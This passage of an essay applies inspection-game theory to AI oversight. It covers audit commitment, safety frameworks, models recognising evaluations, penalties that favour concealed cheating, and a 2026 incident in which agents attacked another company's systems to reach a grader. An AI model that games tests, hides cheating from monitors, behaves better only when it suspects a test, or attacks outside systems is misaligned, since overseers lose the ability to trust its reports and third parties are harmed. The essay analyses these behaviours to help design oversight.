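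| can commit | 9 | just over 10% | none | 0.1 |

The higher penalty halves the overseer's cost if the overseer can commit to its announced audits, but achieves nothing if it can't. Commitment is therefore a critical assumption, in Rodrik's sense, for any claim about what penalties do. The inspection rates are almost the same in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from inspections alone whether an overseer is committed.

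The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out the advantage of commitment in the 1960s, when game theorists were studying arms control. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call it leadership in *Inspection games* and think it applies naturally to inspectors, who can announce a strategy and bind themselves to it.

The agent must also be able to see what the overseer has committed to. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second party observes removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose an agent is certain that the overseer audits 21% of jobs. It will attribute a month with few audits to chance and keep complying, so the overseer can cut audits without losing compliance. But then the agent's certainty is mistaken, so this is not an equilibrium. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens later showed that the argument depends on both sides making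 fixed choices. If they can randomize, there is also an equilibrium in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage when the noise is small.

### Whether penalties reduce crime

The political scientist George Tsebelis applied the uncommitted version of the game to crime. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. Police respond to how much speeding they expect, while the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis calls treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and finds examples in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations. His follow-up reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990).

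In *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1995) objected that Tsebelis has the police sabotaging the legislature to pursue their own goals. That might be right if nobody supervised the police, but the police are supervised. Tullock's simpler explanation for why long sentences sometimes fail to deter was that criminals are unlikely to serve them. The two disagreed about whether the police are committed, so neither needed to find a mistake in the other's mathematics. Tullock is right that supervisors can order patrols to continue, but they can count hours on patrol more easily than they can measure how hard an officer looks, so their orders may bind the police only in part.

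Crime statistics do not settle the matter. Horne and Rauhut (2010), in *Using Laboratory Experiments to Study Law and Crime*, report that studies comparing places or examining policy changes find little if any effect of severer punishment, and that crackdowns work at first but their effect then fades. In surveys, by contrast, people's behavior tends to correlate with the punishment they expect. Tsebelis's game would explain the weak effects, but they would also be weak if people had not noticed the new law. Causation can also run the other way, since legislators may raise penalties because crime is high. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the penalty and observe both sides.

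### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes such an experiment with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, a computer then randomly sorted them into groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of them and could spend 5 points to inspect, earning 10 if they caught a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one.

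A caught thief kept the stolen 5 points and paid the fine, so the equilibrium inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the fine. The equilibrium theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and does not depend on the fine. Horne and Rauhut report the observed averages.

| | Equilibrium, low fine | Equilibrium, high fine | Observed, low fine | Observed, high fine |
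|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 83% | 20% | 54% | 36% |
| Thefts | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine rose, as Tsebelis's argument requires, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, attributes part of the gap between theory and results to slow learning. Under the high fine, theft gradually rose again as participants learned that inspectors were checking less, and it rose most among the people whom the fine had initially deterred most. The experiment ran only 15 rounds under each fine, too few to show where theft would settle, so it is stronger evidence against the theory as an account of the short run than of the long run.

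Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who learn from experience. When these players made no errors, their average behavior matched the equilibrium. When about half of each decision was random, the results resembled the human participants' results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people only because they are imperfect strategists. The simulations show that this explanation is possible, but the researchers chose the amount of randomness to fit the data and acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness.

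A second experiment raised the inspectors' rewards instead of the fine. In theory, thefts should fall and inspections should stay the same. Thefts fell from 47% to 38%, but inspections rose from 39% to 60%. In both experiments, each side responded to the other's incentives, as the theory surprisingly predicts, but also to its own, which contradicts the theory.

The violation rate also depends on who receives the fine. If the overseer in the worked example keeps it, a catch is worth *L* + *P*, and the equilibrium violation rate falls to *c*/(*L* + *P*), or about 7%. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers the rate to about 5%. A bonus for agents found compliant in an inspection increases violations if the overseer pays it, because it makes inspections more expensive. With a bonus of 1, violations rise from 10% to about 18% when the overseer does not keep the fine. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo,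 Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested fines and bonuses in an inspection game in which the theory makes the same two predictions. Fines deterred violations as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory implies. Paying for good behavior may therefore be less counterproductive than the equilibrium analysis suggests.

No inspector in these games could announce a binding inspection rate. The games test the first two rows of the earlier table but not the last two, which rest on theory.

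### Why a lender may not want to audit

Finance economists met the same problem in loan contracts. A borrower knows how well its project has done, but the lender must pay for an audit to find out, a setup called costly state verification. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) starts with the case in which each possible report from the borrower either always or never triggers an audit. Under some further conditions, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum when the project does well, and the lender audits only when the borrower says it cannot pay. Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig reached a similar result in 1985 for a risk-neutral borrower and lender.

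A lender can spend less by auditing low reports at random than by auditing all of them. Suppose it puts 40 into a project that returns 110 or 20 with equal probability, an audit costs it 10, and it must get 40 back on average after paying for audits. If it audits every report of 20, successful borrowers must repay 70, since half of 70 plus half of 10 (the 20 it collects minus the cost of the audit) is 40. If it instead audits a random half of these reports and takes everything from any borrower it catches lying, its average spending on audits falls from 5 to 2.5, and a repayment of 65 is enough. Successful borrowers still gain nothing by lying. An honest one keeps 45, while a liar hands over 20 and has an even chance of keeping the other 90, which is also worth 45 on average.

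Townsend recognized that this possibility was "a major criticism" of his result about debt. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random audits are generally better when the borrower dislikes risk.

The scheme works only if the lender actually audits half of the low reports. In the example, every borrower is honest, so the lender knows that a report of 20 is true. An audit would cost 10 and recover nothing, so the lender is tempted to skip it. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, notes that the early models rule out skipping audits by assuming an outside court that holds both parties to the original contract at no cost. For random audits, Townsend assumed "some machine (urn)" that both parties know to produce the agreed odds.

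Without the machine, honesty can no longer be complete. *Truth-telling and the Role of Limited Liability in Costly State Verification* explains that cheating and auditing then become equilibrium choices. The literature usually treats these choices as random, although the paper finds that truthful reporting can survive in some contracts. In the example, exposing a liar recovers 90, so an audit pays for itself only if at least one low report in nine is false. Successful borrowers therefore lie one time in eight. Once the repayment adjusts so that the lender breaks even, average spending on audits is about 2.9 instead of 2.5.

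That is a small increase compared with the inspection game, in which losing commitment multiplied the overseer's cost by five. A false report of income only moves money from lender to borrower, and an audit gets it back, whereas an undetected violation in the inspection game destroys something. Most of what people fear from AI systems, such as a hidden flaw in safety-critical software, is closer to the inspection game, so the small increase found in lending does not apply.

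A contract can also make auditing worthwhile in itself. In *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement Is a Decision Variable* (Krasa and Villamil, 2000), the lender decides whether to go to court after seeing what the borrower has paid. A borrower who defaults pays nothing voluntarily, so the lender goes to court to get its money. Each side must also resist renegotiating when it learns something new, and a fixed repayment helps because the lender learns from it only that the project did well enough to cover the payment. Under these conditions plain debt is the best contract, while random enforcement is best if both sides can commit.

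Debt is far more common than contracts with audit lotteries. This is consistent with weak commitment by lenders, with poor audits, or with both. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) models the effect of poor audits. When audits are unreliable and the parties may dispute the findings, harsh penalties for a bad audit result become unattractive. In the model, the best contract moves toward standard debt even if the lender can commit to random audits.

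### Random patrols at airports and ports

Townsend's machine has a real counterpart in security. In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built. It scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assigned dog patrols to terminals.

The calculation treats the police as the leader and assumes that a potential attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. Suppose the police have one dog team for two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal causes a loss of 2 at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the team always guards A, the attacker will choose B, and the loss will be 1. If the team instead picks its terminal at random, guarding A two-thirds of the time and B the rest, the expected loss is two-thirds wherever the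 attacker strikes. ARMOR solved a larger version of this problem. It used security staff's estimates of the damage at each target and allowed for several types of attacker. It then drew schedules at random, using the probabilities it had calculated.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related program, IRIS, in 2009 to decide which international flights should carry marshals. Ten teams can cover ten out of 100 flights in about 17 trillion ways, which is too many to list. The researchers instead worked with the probability of covering each flight, then built schedules that marshals could fly. The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. Unlike the earlier programs, it was designed for an attacker who tends to choose better targets but makes mistakes.

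Commitment was plausible in these cases partly because software drew the schedules, and partly because the agencies had little reason to depart from them. They had already hired the officers, and a patrol costs about the same at one terminal as at another. Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011 that, in a broad class of patrol games, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy without commitment. But an overseer who skips an audit saves its cost. These programs are therefore good evidence that an organization can follow a random schedule, but they barely test whether it will keep paying for inspections that find nothing.

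There is little evidence that the patrols deterred anyone. Attacks on airports are so rare that their absence proves little, and the developers relied heavily on simulations and the opinions of security staff. In Boston, a Coast Guard team that took the attacker's point of view judged the port better protected after PROTECT than before. That is some evidence, but it is a before-and-after comparison by the agency itself. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the Transportation Security Administration had no information on how well air marshals deter attacks. Ticket inspections on Los Angeles trains gave the researchers a firmer test, because offenses there are common enough to count. In a controlled trial, schedules from a game model did better than uniformly random ones. Patrols against poaching could be tested in a similar way, because rangers can count snares.

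### Rewards that code pays out

An AI developer can commit to its audits in a way that a lender or a police force cannot, by writing the rule into the training program. If the program sends 21% of a model's answers for a careful check and subtracts 4 points for each violation, it will keep doing so even after a thousand clean checks in a row. The model also doesn't have to believe an announcement, because the rewards it receives shape its behavior.

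The developer can also give up this advantage, as Agarwal and colleagues do by training the auditor along with the solver. This puts their auditor in the position of the Leipzig inspectors. Fixing the audit rate in code would move the same solver from the top half of the inspection table to the bottom half, where penalties reduce the cost of oversight. But a fixed rate cannot respond when a model finds a new way to cheat.

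A commitment to an audit rate written in code is strongest within a single training run, because people can change the code for the next one. A manager who sees months of clean results may lower the rate. If the careful check needs human experts, someone also has to keep paying them. Once the model is in use, training rewards may have stopped altogether, and oversight then depends on whether the developer keeps monitoring the model.

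### Promises that developers publish

A safety framework is a different kind of commitment, a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will require before it develops or releases a model further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. They also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

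The promise is easy to make while models are far from the thresholds. It becomes hard to keep when a model reaches one, a competitor is about to release something similar, and the people who wrote the promise can rewrite it. The theory predicts that developers will revise their frameworks when these start to constrain them, unless something deters them.

Several revisions fit that prediction. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, earlier versions of which had committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.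 The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that stopping alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace.

Other changes went in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its framework covers and expanded the section on models that might resist human control. Developers are also sometimes right to revise a rule when they learn more. A rule written in 2023 for systems nobody had yet built was an incomplete contract, and following it to the letter could waste effort on the wrong risk. The timing and direction of a change are better evidence about a developer's commitment than the fact that it made a change. A developer that loosens a requirement just before having to meet it looks much more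 like the uncommitted overseer than one that adds a new test a year ahead.

An advantage of OpenAI's provision is that it states in advance when the company would relax its requirements. A promise that a company would keep is more useful than a stricter one that it would break. But if every developer has such a provision, one developer's careless release can free all the others from their requirements.

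Law can make promises harder to break. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to make a developer follow its current framework than to stop it from changing that framework, and the penalty is small compared with what a leading developer could lose by delaying a model.

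Another approach is to give the overseer a reason to inspect. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a regulator who sets pollution standards for a firm and can pay to learn how clean its technology is. The regulator cannot commit to inspecting, but it can commit to a standard so strict that the firm will shut down unless it is inspected. A shutdown would leave the regulator with nothing, so it inspects. If inspections are either certain or ruled out, rather than random, the regulator does as well by committing only to standards as by committing to both standards and inspections. Committing only to inspections is never better than committing only to standards, and can be worse.

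A rule that bars the use of untested models would work in much the same way. Developers want to release their models, so they would test them even if nobody held them to a promise to do so. The rule would give them a reason to finish the tests, but not to choose tests that are good at finding problems.

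## How much misconduct the overseer can see

In the previous section's inspection game, an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. Suppose instead that it finds one with probability *d*, the detection probability. An overseer that inspects a share *q* of jobs then catches a violation with probability *qd*. The agent gains *g* if it gets away with the violation and loses *P* if it doesn't, so it no longer expects to gain from a violation once the inspection rate reaches *g*/(*d*(*g* + *P*)).

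With the previous section's gain of 1 and penalty of 4, that rate doubles from 20% to 40% if inspections find only half of violations. If the detection probability is below 0.2, no inspection rate is enough. The table also keeps the earlier costs of 1 for an inspection and 10 for an undetected violation.

| Detection probability | Inspection rate needed | Overseer's cost, with commitment | Violations, without commitment | Overseer's cost, without commitment |
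|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.4 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.8 | 40% | 4 |
| 0.15 | none suffices | 9.5 | 100% | 9.5 |

When the overseer can commit, worse detection adds little to its loss at first. But once the detection probability falls below 0.2, the loss jumps from 1 to 9, because the agent switches from never violating to always violating.

### Low detection, unknown detection and mistaken beliefs

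An overseer that knows its detection probability is low can inspect more, pay for better inspections or raise the penalty. At a detection probability of 0.1, for example, inspecting every job deters misconduct if the penalty is at least 9. An overseer can also be good at detecting most violations but unable to detect one kind, as when nuclear inspectors visit only the sites a country has declared.

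The overseer may also not know the detection probability. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. Planning for the average, 0.5, suggests inspecting 40% of jobs. That is more than enough to deter the agent if the true figure is 0.75, but if it is 0.25 the agent violates every time, and the overseer's average cost over the two cases is 4.9. Inspecting 80% of jobs deters the agent in both cases and costs 0.8. When inspections cost little compared with the harm from violations, the overseer should plan for a detection probability well below its best guess.

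The overseer cannot tell from inspection records alone how much misconduct there is. Four violations found in 100 inspections could mean that there were four violations and inspectors found them all, or that there were 40 and inspectors missed nine out of ten. To estimate the share that inspectors find, the overseer can plant violations and count how many they catch, or send a second team to the same jobs. Suppose the first team finds 30 violations and the second finds 20, with ten on both lists. The first team found half of the 20 violations on the second team's list, which suggests that its 30 are about half of the total, or about 60 violations in all. This estimate is too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden cases.

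The agent acts on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, which may differ from the actual chance. Drivers slow down for an empty speed camera if they think it works, but a hidden camera that catches speeders won't deter drivers who have never heard of it. A model in training responds to how often the monitor actually catches it. A deployed model that reasons about whether anyone will check its work is more like these drivers, because its behavior depends on whether it expects a check.

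### Why most people declare their wages

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's argument about crime to income tax. In their model, taxpayers decide how much income to declare, knowing the chance of an investigation that would uncover everything. If the tax rate is 40% and the total charge on discovered income is 80%, tax included, hiding a dollar saves 40 cents for certain and costs 80 cents if the taxpayer is investigated. It therefore pays to hide at least a little whenever the chance of investigation is below one half. Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of taxpayers, so the model seems to predict evasion almost everywhere. Some economists took the high rate of compliance as a sign that people are more honest than the model assumes.

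*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 individual taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some recipients that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the people in their group would be.

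The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties reported.

These results largely vindicate the model, because they show that its users had put in the wrong chance of detection. A computer can compare every declared wage with the employer's report, so a false one is almost certain to be caught even if human audits are rare. A cash payment for painting a fence leaves no such record, so the same person may be able to hide that payment but not a salary.

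The researchers randomly assigned audits and letters but not kinds of income, so some of the contrast between wages and self-reported income may come from differences between the people who earn them. Auditors could also count only the evasion they found, so the true amount was probably higher. But the response to the letters came from a randomized comparison, and it appeared only in self-reported income, where the theory allows one.

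An overseer of AI systems can create an equivalent of the employer's report by using separate software that the agent cannot alter to record what the agent does. This raises the probability of detection only for misconduct that the software records.

### Who finds corporate fraud

Outside auditors examine the accounts of every listed company each year. The inspection rate is therefore about as high as it can be, and deterrence depends on what the inspections find.

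Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main market regulator, exposed 7%. Many of those who exposed more cases come across relevant information in their ordinary work, whereas the Commission has to search for it.

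Money also affects whether people report fraud. Anyone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such frauds are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases but only 14% of the cases in other industries. Most whistleblowers have less to gain and risk a lot by reporting. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Auditors who exposed a client were more likely to lose that client than auditors who kept quiet. Official inspectors can still improve. The share of cases exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

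All these percentages describe frauds that somebody exposed. To estimate how many stay hidden, the same three economists later used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. When the scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look closely. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting only frauds that began before the scandal and came to light by the end of 2003. If the extra scrutiny uncovered all the fraud at the former Andersen clients, and fraud was equally common in both groups, then dividing the exposure rate at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that normal scrutiny finds.

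Their best estimate is that one third of fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had looked similar to the other group or slightly better on eight measures of misconduct, which supports the assumption that fraud was equally common in both. The assumption that extra scrutiny found all the fraud is doubtful, but if it is wrong, an even smaller share comes to light.

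The chance that a fraud is exposed by any route, including journalists and employees, is one third, so the annual audit alone catches less than a third of frauds. With a one-third chance of exposure, fraud is profitable unless the penalty is at least twice the gain. More frequent audits of the same quality would not necessarily help, because a well-hidden fraud may get past the auditors every time.

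### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and turned on full emissions controls only during testing. About 590,000 cars of model years 2009 to 2016 had this software, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software.

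Emissions testing was routine and the penalties were large. Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay $2.8 billion in a criminal case and $1.5 billion in civil ones. But its software could distinguish the laboratory test from normal driving, so the test had almost no chance of catching the violation, however often it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that they were higher than in the laboratory. A week after accusing the company in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its testing.

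A small change to the inspection game illustrates how many more tests the overseer needs when the agent can often recognize them. Suppose the tests catch every violation, but the agent recognizes 80% of them and mistakes 20% of real jobs for tests. It behaves whenever it suspects a test. When it suspects nothing, it expects to gain from a violation unless at least one in five such jobs is a test. To reach that proportion, the overseer has to make half of all jobs tests. Of 100 jobs, 50 are then tests, and the agent fails to suspect ten of these and 40 of the real jobs. If the agent could not tell tests from real jobs, 20 tests per 100 jobs would be enough.

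If the overseer examines real jobs after the agent has finished, the agent has no test to recognize while it works. This is like measuring a car's emissions on the road instead of in a lab. But any harm has already happened by the time of the review, so developers also stage tests before they release a model.

### Whether AI systems can tell tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial families the newest model did best. The agent in the worked example would score 0.8. If an agent were right 89% of the time about both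 tests and real jobs, the overseer would have to make two thirds of all jobs tests.

These scores measure an ability that the researchers deliberately elicited, by choosing the questions that worked best for each model. In ordinary use, a model may never assess whether it is being tested. Among transcripts of real use, which model had produced the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, so the measurement depends on style as well as setting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal states of each of six models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which describes experiments on 37 open models, concluded that "evaluation awareness" covers several distinct things, and that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which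 of them was measured.

Deterrence depends on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, and many barely do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and how often it complies when it thinks it isn't.

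*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in emissions tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

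One newer model seems to react more strongly. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The test used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They also fit those of Hsu and Arnesen better than they first appear, because the model could learn from the added line what the benchmark measures, as well as that it was in a benchmark.

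Anthropic's audit of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not say how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can turn 43% into a detection probability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Developers can rely less on staged tests by monitoring models during real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment as one of its three approaches, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

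### How a penalty can favor concealment

In the inspection game so far, the detection probability has been fixed. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, lets the agent give up some payoff to lower it. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats training as a form of selection in which behavior that earns more reward spreads.

In the model, the agent earns 1 for completing a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that the task is unsolvable. Cheating costs *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. A monitor checks every task and catches open cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*<sub>K</sub>. Honest work costs *e* and succeeds if the task is solvable. On an unsolvable task, an honest agent gives up and earns nothing.

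Suppose the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Open cheating then yields 1 − *d*<sub>O</sub> − *k* on average, and concealed cheating yields 1 − *d*<sub>K</sub> − *c* − *k*. Concealed cheating has the higher payoff when the gap in detection rates, *d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub>, exceeds the cost of concealment, *c*. The table gives the payoffs when *c* and *k* are 0.05 each, the cost of honest work is 0.2, and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but 30% of concealed cheating.

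| Action | Cheating rewarded | Reward withheld if detected | Cheating never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the agent the most reward on every task. Afterwards, honest work is most rewarding on solvable tasks, and the agent switches to concealed cheating on unsolvable ones. If 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent knows which, the true rate of cheating falls from 100% to 30%. The share of tasks that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 9%, so a developer who watches only the monitor will think the problem is nearly solved.

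To deter concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks, the monitor has to catch it with probability above 1 − *c* − *k*, which is 90% in the example. This is the formula from the start of the section, applied to the case where every job is inspected. The probability has to be this high because an agent that escapes detection gains 0.9, while one that is caught loses only the 0.1 it spent on cheating and concealing.

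An additional fine helps, but it also makes concealment more attractive compared with open cheating. In the example, the fine has to exceed twice the reward for a completed task. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest jobs, the fine has to exceed three times the reward. If honest work triggers the monitor as often as concealed cheating does, no fine is large enough.

An agent that cannot tell which tasks are solvable will conceal cheating on more tasks, including some it could have done honestly. Honest work has an expected payoff of 0.8 times the chance that the task is solvable, so concealed cheating yields more on any task that the agent thinks has more than a 25% chance of being unsolvable.

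### How far the evidence supports Hochberg's model

Hochberg lists nine published experiments in which training or selection acted against detected misbehavior, and the results broadly agree with the economic model. In one, Cundy and Gleave penalized language models for answers that a lie detector flagged. The language models deceived in over 85% of responses when the detector was less accurate, and answered honestly when it was more accurate. But none of the experiments measured the costs and detection probabilities in the economic model, so they support the direction of the effect but not the 90% threshold.

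Data that Hochberg reanalyzed give less support to a general warning against penalties. In 266 training runs, other researchers had rewarded models for passing a visible programming test and penalized them according to a score meant to indicate deception. A solution that passes the visible test but fails hidden tests may be a cheat or simply wrong. Harsher penalties were associated with fewer large gaps between the visible and hidden pass rates. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of the 90 runs with the highest penalty.

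The deception score was still a poor guide to which runs to trust. Of the 119 runs with a low score, 75 had a gap above 10 points. A second check on the score narrowed these 119 runs to 67, of which 33 still had a gap that large. So penalties can reduce bad behavior while the score that triggers them remains unreliable. A developer needs evidence from outside the monitor to know how much the behavior has changed.

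Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between models. In the worked example, an independent monitor that caught 70% of concealed cheating would flag 21% of jobs after the penalty, while the training monitor would flag 9%. If cheating had stopped, both would flag nothing. Agreement between the monitors is reassuring only if they don't share blind spots. A model that recognizes when it is being examined can also defeat the comparison.

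### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

The last column of the payoff table shows why it is better to make cheating earn nothing. If a developer repairs the faulty test that rewarded cheating, the agent gains nothing even if it hides its cheating, so the detection probability no longer matters. The agent then does best by working honestly on solvable tasks and giving up on the rest. The difficulty is finding the faults, since developers repair the ones their monitors reveal and the ones that remain are those nobody has noticed.

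The developer can also keep the penalty and reward the agent for reporting that a task cannot be solved. In the example, concealed cheating on an unsolvable task earns the agent 0.6, so a reward of 0.7 makes an honest report the better choice. The agent might then also report hard but solvable tasks, so the developer has to check some reports and give no reward for those it finds to be false. The right share to check in this example is about 19%. At that rate, the agent does best by working honestly when its doubt that the task can be solved is below 25%, and by reporting when its doubt is higher. With fewer checks, the agent gives up too readily, and with more, it still cheats and conceals it when its doubt is moderate.

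Even at the right rate, the agent abandons tasks it considers up to 75% likely to be solvable, and a developer may see that as a large loss. To calculate the rate, the developer needs to know the payoff from concealed cheating, which depends on the unknown detection probability. The timing of the reward also matters. In some of Hochberg's simulations of a small network, reports failed to replace concealed cheating in about half of the runs, and in every run that used a common training algorithm. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented nearly all these failures. We don't yet know whether large language models would respond the same way.

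### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, about 1,200 AI agents began to coordinate. Some 700 of them attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. This fits Hochberg's emphasis on unsolvable tasks, but Hochberg does not claim that a penalty in training caused the agents' behavior.

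The incident also shows how far an agent's belief can differ from the facts. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce correct answers, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. They were responding to a check that is in the published benchmark but was not in OpenAI's version.

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the decision to join the attack as a mean field game, in which each member of a large crowd responds to the state of the whole crowd rather than to particular individuals. Graber proves that an agent attacks only if it thinks the check is likely enough. The threshold is the perceived hazard of attacking divided by the sum of that hazard and the most that attacks could help agents get past the check. If the hazard is 1 and the most help is 4, no agent attacks while it thinks a check is less than 20% likely.

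In the inspection game, expecting a check has the usual effect of making agents behave better, but in Graber's model it makes an attack worthwhile, because the agents can try to influence the check's outcome.

Independent evidence supports the motive. Outside investigators classified 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as seeking access to the grader or information about it. Graber did not need to fit a model to learn this, and the finding makes belief about the grader a plausible part of the explanation.

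Graber's model redescribes the timing of the attack but does not explain it. The first version did not match the record, so Graber revised it in stages, using each mismatch to decide what to change. In the final version, agents with different beliefs encounter a series of public discoveries, each of which lowers the level of belief at which an agent gains by attacking. A handful of coordinating agents make the discoveries, and the model takes the dates of the discoveries from the record. The agents no longer need to influence one another, so the mean field part of the theory is unused and only a simple threshold rule remains. Such a rule can match many different histories if the modeler may choose the beliefs and the dates afterwards.

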